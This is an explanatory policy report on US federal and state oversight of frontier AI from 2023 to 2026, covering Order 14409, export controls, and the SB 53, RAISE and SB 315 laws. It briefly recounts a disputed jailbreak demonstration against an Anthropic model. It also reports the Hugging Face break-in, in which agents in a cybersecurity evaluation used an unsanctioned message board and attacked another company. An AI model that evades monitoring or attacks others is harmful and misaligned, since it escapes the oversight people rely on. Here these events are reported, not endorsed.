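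A president can revoke an executive order without giving reasons, but an agency that wants to repeal a regulation must usually publish its plan, consider comments and explain its decision. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court set aside the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule that required airbags or automatic seat belts, because the agency had not given good enough reasons for the repeal. Export controls are largely exempt from these requirements, so they are easier to remove than most regulations.

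### The 2025 action plan

Order 14179 also called for an action plan within 180 days, and the administration published it in July 2025. The White House says the plan calls for removing "onerous regulations that hinder America's ability to lead" in AI. The plan was a list of recommendations to agencies, so it had even less legal force than an order. It could change what developers had to do only if an agency then used its own powers.

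The plan still recommended that CAISI, the testing center inside NIST, work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. The administration thus objected mainly to imposing requirements on developers and to the broader social aims of Biden's policy, such as fairness. Trump described Order 14110 as "my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry" in his December 2025 order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025).

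### Order 14409 clause by clause

By the spring of 2026 the administration was worried about models that could find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic had announced a model called Mythos that it considered too dangerous to release to the public. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Mythos partly inspired a proposed order on AI safety that Trump then backed away from. He signed Order 14409 on 2 June. *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (Defense One, 2026) reports that an earlier draft asked for 90 days of access to new models, while the signed version asks for up to 30 days. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) found the signed text nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May, so most of the wording was settled by then.

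Section 3 of the order (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) deals with new models and contains commands only for officials.

Section 3(a) gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials. The government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate". Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train a model to score just under the threshold, and for attackers to learn what the government fears most. But it also means a developer may not know whether its model is covered until it asks.

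**The voluntary framework, section 3(b).** The same agencies had to design a framework through which developers "would be able to" do the following:

1. Ask the government whether a model under development is covered.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which might include companies that run critical infrastructure.
3. Help the government choose those partners.

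The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still fit the description. The period also comes before release to trusted partners, which may come weeks before public release. The government must protect the developer's secrets, but the order leaves the terms of that protection to the framework.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. An agency therefore cannot cite section 3 as its authority for a licensing scheme. The clause does not forbid an agency to restrict a model under another law, and section 5(a) states that the order does not impair any authority that agencies have by law. The government can therefore request voluntary cooperation under the order while still using statutes to compel companies to act. The Congressional Research Service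 notes that the administration also required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, and suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' compliance with the order.

Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government or any other person. This clause is standard, and Orders 14148 and 14179 also contain it. A hospital worried about cyberattacks could not sue under the order if officials never built the benchmark, nor could Tamarisk if they kept its model for 60 days. To sue, Tamarisk would need a written agreement with the government or a statute, such as one that protects trade secrets. A careful developer therefore has good reason to settle the terms in a contract before it hands over a model.

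Other parts of the order have more effect within the government. Section 2 directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to issue "Binding Operational Directives", but these bind civilian federal agencies, not AI developers. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Trump could not create a crime by order, so the section lists existing statutes on identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud.

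An order also cannot provide money. Order 14409 depends on funds that Congress has already approved. The Treasury was supposed to set up a new clearinghouse on software flaws within 30 days, but the Congressional Research Service found that it had not specifically requested any funds for this. The service also identified three ways the review of models could miss a danger: a major developer could decline to take part, the secret criteria could be too narrow, or 30 days could be too short to find the problem. A compulsory scheme would remove only the first of these. Developers that do take part also face some risk, since they may be asked probing questions about their training data and test results, and the government's files on many models would be an attractive target for spies.

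### Changes of direction from 2023 to 2026

| Date | Federal action | What it required of developers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Order 14110 | Nothing until Commerce acted |
| 26 January 2024 | Commerce sends its survey | Compulsory reports |
| 11 September 2024 | Commerce proposes quarterly reports | Nothing, since the rule never became final |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Order 14110 | The reporting program ends |
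| 23 January 2025 | Trump signs Order 14179 | Nothing |
| July 2025 | The administration publishes its action plan | Nothing |
| 5 May 2026 | CAISI signs testing agreements with three more developers | Testing by agreement |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs Order 14409 | Nothing, though it asks for access before release |
| 29 September 2026 | Trump and six companies sign an accord | Controls and audits that the companies promise to carry out |

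The change of president in January 2025 ended the only federal program in the table that was compulsory for developers. But the sharpest recent change in policy came within one administration. In early 2025 Trump's stated aim was to remove barriers to AI development. By June 2026 he was asking developers to let intelligence and security agencies examine their most capable models before release. The law had not changed in between, but models had become much better at hacking and officials had begun to treat them as a security problem.

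Observers disagree about how large this turn was. Cameron calls it a "fundamental shift" from a hands-off approach. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as broadly continuing the federal approach, which has relied on voluntary evaluations, partnerships with industry and agencies' existing powers. Both descriptions are fair, because the administration changed what it wanted from developers but did not use the order to compel them. Cameron goes too far, though, in also calling Biden's policy voluntary, because it required reports under the Defense Production Act in addition to the voluntary commitments of 2023.

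The Congressional Research Service notes a shift in focus from AI safety, which includes making models act in line with human values, toward AI security, which includes protection against cyberattacks. Order 14110 addressed biological weapons and self-copying models as well as software flaws. The benchmark in Order 14409 measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that was good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not be covered.

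The president's public statements moved back toward self-regulation in September 2026. On the day of the accord, he told reporters, "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). He also promised never to stifle the technology's growth, despite AI executives' calls that month for a slowdown. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance also praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (AFP, 2026) connects the president's position to competition with China and to advice from Nvidia's Jensen Huang and former White House AI adviser David Sacks.

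These statements did not revoke Order 14409 or limit the statutes that agencies can use against developers. The order Trump signed the same day, replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", has a similar limit. It can change the words federal agencies use, but only Congress can rewrite the statutory definition of artificial intelligence that Order 14179 relied on.

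## The 2026 US review of new models and whether it is voluntary

Order 14409 states that it does not create a mandatory license for new AI models. Ten days after President Trump signed it, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreign national could use its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The administration calls its review of new models voluntary, but critics on the left and right say it amounts to licensing.

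### The order that took two models offline

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June. It had ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a filing in a lawsuit over government records. Without a license, Anthropic could not give access to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including its own employees in the United States. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply. Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

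The two sides dispute what led to this. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes the account of David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. In his account, a company that both sides trusted, reportedly Amazon, demonstrated a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). Officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable. Sacks says Anthropic refused, and the government turned to export controls as a last resort.

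Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. As the company understood it, the jailbreak consisted mainly of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. This had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. At that point the government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence, so outsiders can't easily tell who was right.

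On 26 June Commerce exempted certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June Lutnick ended the requirement for both models, and both were available again by 1 July.

### What an "is informed" letter allows

Export controls usually work through public lists of items that companies need a license to export. The Commerce Department can act faster with an "is informed" letter, which tells one company in confidence that a particular export now needs a license. The requirement takes effect immediately, without a public comment period. Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

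The letter to Anthropic cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to require a license for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

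It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a customer abroad receives answers to prompts but never the model's weights or source code. Commerce said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that Commerce did not already have that power.

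Commerce could reply that access lets a foreign company copy a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers, a practice called distillation. But export rules exclude the compiled form of a program from a similar restriction, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that some of a model's answers are controlled technology because they help people build cyberweapons. He considers the government's authority plausible, but to ban all foreign use, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers.

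Commerce therefore had a much better case for controlling the weights than for controlling ordinary use. That distinction didn't help Anthropic much in June, because a company whose best products are offline loses customers while it waits for a court to rule. Anthropic complied, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the requirement a week later.

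### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked it to limit the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

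OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to around 20 partners, and the government had to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had expected to stagger the release but not to face such severe restrictions. It called the arrangement a short-term step and wrote that it didn't believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch. The restriction thus lasted about two weeks, which is short compared with drug or aircraft approval but costly in a market where rivals release new models every few months.

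### What is known about the August framework

Order 14409 gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. Data Privacy and Security Insider reports that the National Cyber Director's office sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which jointly submitted edits. On 4 August officials went through the finished document at the White House with invited companies, including Meta, Nvidia and the three that had submitted edits. Most of what outsiders know about the document comes from people briefed on those meetings, whose accounts appear in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

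| Question | What is known | What is not known |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks | How officials define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk" |
| Who tests them? | Officials from several parts of the administration, while the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered | Who leads the review |
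| What do they test for? | Cyber capabilities, using a classified benchmark | What result would worry them |
| How long does it take? | Up to 30 days, preferably with a model close to release | Whether officials can ask for more time |
| How do they protect the model? | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access | How strict those limits are |
| What happens next? | Trusted partners get the model before the public | Who the partners are, and what officials do if they find a danger |

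In mid-August, after the briefing, the government had still not finalized what NIST and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would do, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It is also unclear how the review fits with the tests that CAISI, NIST's testing center, runs under its own agreements with developers.

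The limits on employees' access could be the most demanding part of the framework. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, takes them to mean that a developer's staff could make little or no use of a model during the review. If so, the framework would restrict internal use, which many proposals for regulating AI do not cover. But because officials prefer to review models that are nearly ready for release, staff may already have used a model for months before the review begins.

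### The decision to keep the framework private

The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and many observers expected to read the framework. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official says that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". In September, more than two dozen groups asked for the framework's release, according to Semafor. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) lists both the consumer group Public Citizen and the free-market R Street Institute among the signatories.

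Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes the concentration of executive power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but on 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index of those records. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government withheld it partly under the exemption for classified information, although the White House official had implied in August that it was unclassified.

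The index also shows that the government clears individual customers to use covered models before release. It lists 28 messages to AI developers, dated from 25 June to 17 September, that name trusted partners the government had cleared. The clearances therefore began before the framework existed and continued after officials had finished it. Officials drew the partners' names from confidential customer lists.

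The government cited a draft executive order from May as the legal authority for the framework, but it also withheld that order. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, writes for Protect Democracy that the process has no legal authority of any kind. This objection is serious if companies aren't free to decline, but it goes too far if they are, since the government needs little authority to make a request.

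### The argument that this is licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, makes the fullest case that it is. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for Lawfare, calls the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system". He sets out the reasoning in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and it runs roughly as follows:

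1. In June, the government forced two models off the market under a law it had never used that way.
2. Every other developer saw this and could expect similar treatment.
3. Two weeks later, OpenAI accepted limits it didn't want. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news".
4. OpenAI released the model widely only after the government approved.
5. The government therefore decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it first and when the public can have it, as a licensing authority would.

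Conner accepts that no single step amounts to licensing, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He mainly worries that a president could abuse the process, for example by secretly giving early access to one party's national committee but not the other's, or by holding back a company's model while a favored rival released its own. He wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

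People with quite different politics have reached the same conclusion. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" more burdensome than Biden's policy. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, complains that nobody knows how to qualify, including the officials who decide.

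### The argument that it is voluntary

The argument that the review is voluntary starts from the order, which calls the framework voluntary and says it does not create a licensing requirement. An article in Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a permit system without a statute behind it. PBS reports that when Trump signed the order, the White House said it was not overseeing all new models, because doing so would chill free speech and innovation.

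The leading developers also helped design the review, and three of them edited the draft. Just before the August briefing, OpenAI's Chris Lehane wrote that the expected framework "could be an important step" toward clear national rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). Companies have reasons to want a review, since government testers may find a flaw before criminals do, and a developer that cooperated is in a better position if something later goes wrong.

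The disclaimer does little to settle whether the review is voluntary, though, because Commerce used export control law and never relied on the order. The companies' consent is better evidence, but a company may help write rules because it expects to be bound by them either way. Judging by its statements in June, OpenAI seems to have gone along reluctantly.

### What happens to a company that refuses

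The government has asked for three different things, and refusing them may have different consequences.

If Sacks's account is accurate, Anthropic refused a request to withdraw Fable, which was already on sale. Commerce then compelled it to, so the request was compulsory in practice. But the case doesn't show what happens to a company that declines to be tested, because Anthropic had worked with the US government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch.

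**Limiting a release.** OpenAI agreed to limit its release, so nobody knows what would have happened if it had refused, but the request probably worked much like an order. The factors that the Supreme Court accepted as signs of coercion in *NRA v. Vullo* give some guidance. The two White House offices that made the request had little regulatory power, but Commerce had just used its own against OpenAI's main rival. That gave OpenAI reason to perceive a threat, whether or not anybody made one. It is not publicly known what tone the officials took or whether they mentioned consequences. OpenAI said that agreeing was "the strongest path to broader availability", which suggests that it expected a refusal to delay the wide release longer.

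No developer is publicly known to have refused to submit a model for testing under the August framework. A source told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the scheme relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". That is weaker pressure than a threatened ban, but a developer that refused would release its model knowing that officials could still send it a letter.

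For a US company with a leading closed model, then, the review is voluntary in law but probably not in practice. "Licensing" still overstates it in one way, because a developer that gets no answer can legally release its model, and the government must act on a disputed legal basis to stop it. A developer willing to risk its product in court could release without an answer, but a more cautious one would wait for approval.

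### Comparison with an open statute

Congress could write similar powers into a public law, and several pending bills would make access mandatory. The table compares a well-drafted statute of that kind with what the government did in 2026.

| | Export-control letter | August framework | Open statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Ninety minutes, without specific reasons | Invited companies know the terms, and the benchmark is classified | Everyone can read the rules before they apply |
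| Appeal | Talks with officials, or a lawsuit | No published procedure | Deadlines, written reasons and a court |
| Equal treatment | Two models from one company | Closed models only, under undefined terms | The same test for every company that fits the definition |
| Smaller developers | Commerce could send one to any company | Many were not briefed | They can see what they would have to do, but may struggle to afford it |

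The lack of a clear appeal is probably the worst of these defects. The export control statute exempts most of Commerce's decisions from the usual law for challenging federal agencies, so a developer would have to argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the June action either, and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

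Unequal treatment is harder to prove. Some observers suspect the government singled Anthropic out, because it reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber skills and was already fighting the company in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk. But within two weeks the government also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6, though through a request rather than an order like the one it gave Anthropic.

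Some of the secrecy is reasonable. The benchmark is one example, and a list of trusted partners is another, because it would show attackers which companies hold powerful unreleased models. There seems to be much less reason to stop developers from reading the rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and access logs before they decide whether to take part. Commerce could also treat companies more evenly without waiting for Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could publish a control with technical thresholds for the models that concern it, so that every developer would know whether the control covered its models.

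Smaller developers have complained most about being left out. People in the industry told Semafor that companies officials didn't brief may not volunteer because they know too little about the terms. Nolan reports that companies working with open-weight models, which anyone can download, aren't sure whether they could submit one or what would happen if they did. They fear that customers will come to prefer closed models that seem "government-approved". Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview.

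A company left out of the framework also has some advantages, since it doesn't have to lock up its model for 30 days or share its customer list. This could help it catch up with the leaders. The complaint about approval is a prediction about what customers will do, and Nolan cites no lost sale. The complaint about access to the rules is already well founded, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google edited a document that their smaller competitors still cannot read.

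## State laws on frontier developers and federal attempts to override them

California, New York and Illinois have public rules for frontier models, whereas not every developer can read the federal review framework of August 2026. All three state laws require large developers to write and publish their own safety frameworks, follow them, and report serious incidents to the state. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, although SB 315's rules on frameworks and audits start a year later. Federal officials and members of Congress have tried since 2025 to stop states from regulating AI, but all three acts remain law.

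### Why the laws are lighter than SB 1047

California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent mass harm, to be able to shut their models down, and to hire outside auditors. It would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, so a court could have rejected a developer's decision that a model was safe enough.

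According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), one criticism of the bill was that its fixed threshold could become obsolete. Eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening against it, according to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* quotes his call for an approach "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

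Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53. A California State Assembly analysis says the bill takes "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. The bill still lost some provisions before it passed. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened it after lobbying by the technology industry.

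There is a reasonable case for the lighter design apart from the politics. Ziosi (2026) writes in *Trust but Verify* that legislators who act early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies produce evidence that later laws can use. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

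### What the three laws require

New York and Illinois copied California's thresholds for frontier models and large developers, along with most of its definitions. The laws define a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. The laws do not cover discrimination or job losses.

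A large developer's framework has to cover ten topics, including how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, uses outside evaluators, protects model weights, and manages risks from using its models internally. California and New York require frameworks on the same topics, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls them identical, but the wording of the requirements differs slightly. California requires a developer to explain how it "approaches" each topic, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. Since vagueness is the main weakness of existing frameworks, New York's wording could matter if the state enforces it.

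| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days of discovery | Report within 72 hours of having reason to believe one occurred | Same as New York |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
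| Risks from internal use | Summary every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Same, but the state must agree to a different schedule | Same as New York |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Registration | None | Every two years, with a share of the state's costs | Every year, with a share of the state's costs |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who manage the risk of critical incidents | No provision | Protects the same group as California |
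| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general |
| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

Smaller frontier developers also have to publish basic facts about each new model, report critical incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. But the main penalty clause in each law names only large developers. A small company that hid an incident would break the law but not face a fine under that clause, although the state might be able to use another law against it.

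The fines are small for the companies that do face them. One million dollars is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any large frontier developer. The laws will probably influence these companies less through fines than through publicity and the risk that a proven violation will help someone else sue them.

New York and Illinois go a little further by requiring registration. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state unless it has filed a current statement naming its owners and contacts. This resembles licensing, except that the state doesn't assess the model. The penalty for failing to file is only $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees.

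New York's office can also write new rules, including extra reporting duties. California gave no one this power; its Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year but can only recommend that the legislature change them. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is the only one of the three that requires outsiders to check compliance. The auditor must have experience with people who understand frontier safety and no financial interest in the developer, and can see unredacted documents. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but can't make the payment depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. This improves on the White House accord of September 2026, under which the auditor reports only to the company and its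 board. But Illinois's auditors check only whether a developer follows the act and its own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily.

**Whistleblowers.** SB 53 forbids retaliation against "covered employees" who tell the authorities or their managers about a violation or about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. These are only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes late amendments for narrowing the group. An engineer who trains models and notices something alarming might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would still protect her if she reported a breach of SB 53, but it would be harder for her to safely report a danger that didn't involve breaking the law.

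California's SB 53 gives whistleblowers stronger protection in court than Illinois's frontier AI law. Under SB 53, an employee who wins can recover attorney's fees, and once she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. The whistleblower section of the Illinois law contains neither rule. Both laws require large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, with monthly updates to the employee and quarterly summaries to directors, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) credits Illinois with stronger protection because of this requirement.

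### How a pledge becomes a duty, and how a company can change it

Suppose the framework of Tamarisk, the fictional developer, contains this sentence: "Independent experts will test every frontier model for help with biological weapons before we release it." As a pledge, it is enforceable only if officials can show that breaking it deceived customers. SB 53, in the text reproduced by AGORA, changes this as follows:

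1. Tamarisk has to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. It includes the sentence.
2. The law requires Tamarisk to "comply with" its framework. If it releases a model without the tests, it has broken the law, even if no customer ever read the sentence and the model harms nobody.
3. When it releases the model, Tamarisk must publish a report stating how far outside evaluators were involved. An honest report reveals the violation, and a knowingly false one is a second violation.
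4. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

Tamarisk could avoid all this by changing the sentence to "We may use independent experts where appropriate." No agency has to approve the new version, but Tamarisk must publish it with a justification within 30 days of a material change. The law sets no standard for the justification. It also isn't clear that Tamarisk must disclose the change before releasing the model. It might revise its framework on 1 March, release the model on 2 March and publish the revision on 30 March. The attorney general could argue that the published version binds the company until a new one replaces it, but no court has decided the point.

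A company can also keep its legal promises separate from its more ambitious ones. In December 2025 Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its older, voluntary scaling policy. A promise that appears only in the voluntary document may not be enforceable under the act, although California could argue that it is, because the statute broadly defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks.

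SB 53's rule on rewriting frameworks improves on earlier practice. Zhu found that developers had often weakened their frameworks without mentioning it. Under SB 53, a large developer can lower its standards, but it must do so publicly and give a reason, and it must meet its existing standards until then.

### Enforcement so far

No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known, and the other two laws are not yet in force. Companies write the frameworks they must follow, so whether they have complied can depend on the wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with strong cyber capabilities. OpenAI replied that it had complied because the framework required the safeguards only if a model could also act autonomously for long periods, though it conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

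The July break-in at Hugging Face was a bigger test. According to Pho, the state said it did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. That is understandable given how the statute defines a critical safety incident. Three of the four categories require death, bodily injury, or harm on the scale of a catastrophe, and the break-in caused none of these. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit such behavior. One could argue that the fourth category applied because hundreds of agents used an unsanctioned message board and attacked another company. But this is hard to argue, since the agents were in a cybersecurity evaluation and the law gives no measure of increased risk.

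This gap is serious because incidents that fall short of catastrophe are the best available warning of worse ones, and the main purpose of SB 53 is to collect evidence. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho that Newsom should have signed the earlier one, SB 1047. That bill would have covered more. New York and Illinois set shorter deadlines, but these would not have helped here because both states copied SB 53's definition of an incident. When California sued OpenAI over the break-in, it relied on consumer protection and nuisance law.

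Starting in January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized summaries of incidents. These may tell outsiders a little more, but the incident reports themselves are exempt from public records requests.

### The moratorium that the Senate removed

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. Senators rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money so that it would fit the rules for budget bills. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

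SB 53 was not yet law, but the moratorium would probably have blocked it. The vote left states free to regulate, but not all 99 senators necessarily wanted that. Some objected mainly to losing state laws on child safety or the use of musicians' voices, and many would accept a federal override if it came with federal rules.

### The December 2025 order and its results

President Trump tried again by executive order on 11 December 2025. The order directed officials to put pressure on states by several routes:

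- **Lawsuits.** The attorney general had to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and did so in January 2026.
- **Funding.** The Commerce Department had to identify "onerous" state laws and, as far as federal law allows, deny the states concerned part of their money from a $42 billion broadband program. Other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their grants.
- **Federal standards.** The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules, and the Federal Trade Commission had to explain when federal law on deception overrides state laws that make models alter truthful answers.

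A suit against the frontier laws would face difficulties. One likely claim is that they burden interstate trade, but in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. Like the California law, the frontier laws treat local and outside companies alike. There is also no federal statute on frontier safety for them to conflict with.

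A free-speech claim is more likely to succeed. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handle hate speech and similar content, because the state was compelling them to give opinions on contested subjects. A developer could make the same objection to explaining what it considers a catastrophic risk. California would answer that test results for weapons assistance are facts about a product, and that argument seems right for most of what SB 53 requires.

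The threat to withhold broadband funding can work without a court victory, but it has two weaknesses. Congress created the broadband program and set its terms, so an agency that adds an unrelated condition risks being sued. A large state might also decide that it can do without the money.

The results so far are modest. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems, but that law concerned uses of AI rather than frontier development, and the state has since replaced it. In August, KPMG (2026) still described a challenge to the frontier laws as a possibility. The order also did not stop states from enacting new frontier laws. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act days after the order, as the National Law Review notes, and Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Hochul did have the RAISE Act amended to match California's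 law more closely, but according to DWT, she said this was because the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity".

SB 53 also leaves room for federal action without litigation. It does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, so a confidentiality clause in a federal contract might displace one of its reporting duties. All three laws also let a developer follow an equivalent federal rule instead, once the state has approved it. California and New York allow this only for incident reports, while Illinois allows it for the whole act if the federal rule also requires independent audits. The federal rule can be a guidance document. A developer that chooses to follow the guidance breaks state law if it then departs from it, so a voluntary federal standard would become compulsory for that developer.

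### The dispute over differing state rules

Opponents of state regulation worry about a patchwork, the word Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) use in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* for the growing set of state AI laws. A developer must track which reports each agency requires and when they are due, and the number of agencies grows with each new law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* attributes the federal government's opposition to concern that overregulation will discourage AI development. Opponents can also object on principle that California's rules affect people in Texas who had no vote on them, because a developer normally trains one model for the whole country. Federal officials also have classified knowledge of cyber and biological threats that a state emergency office lacks.

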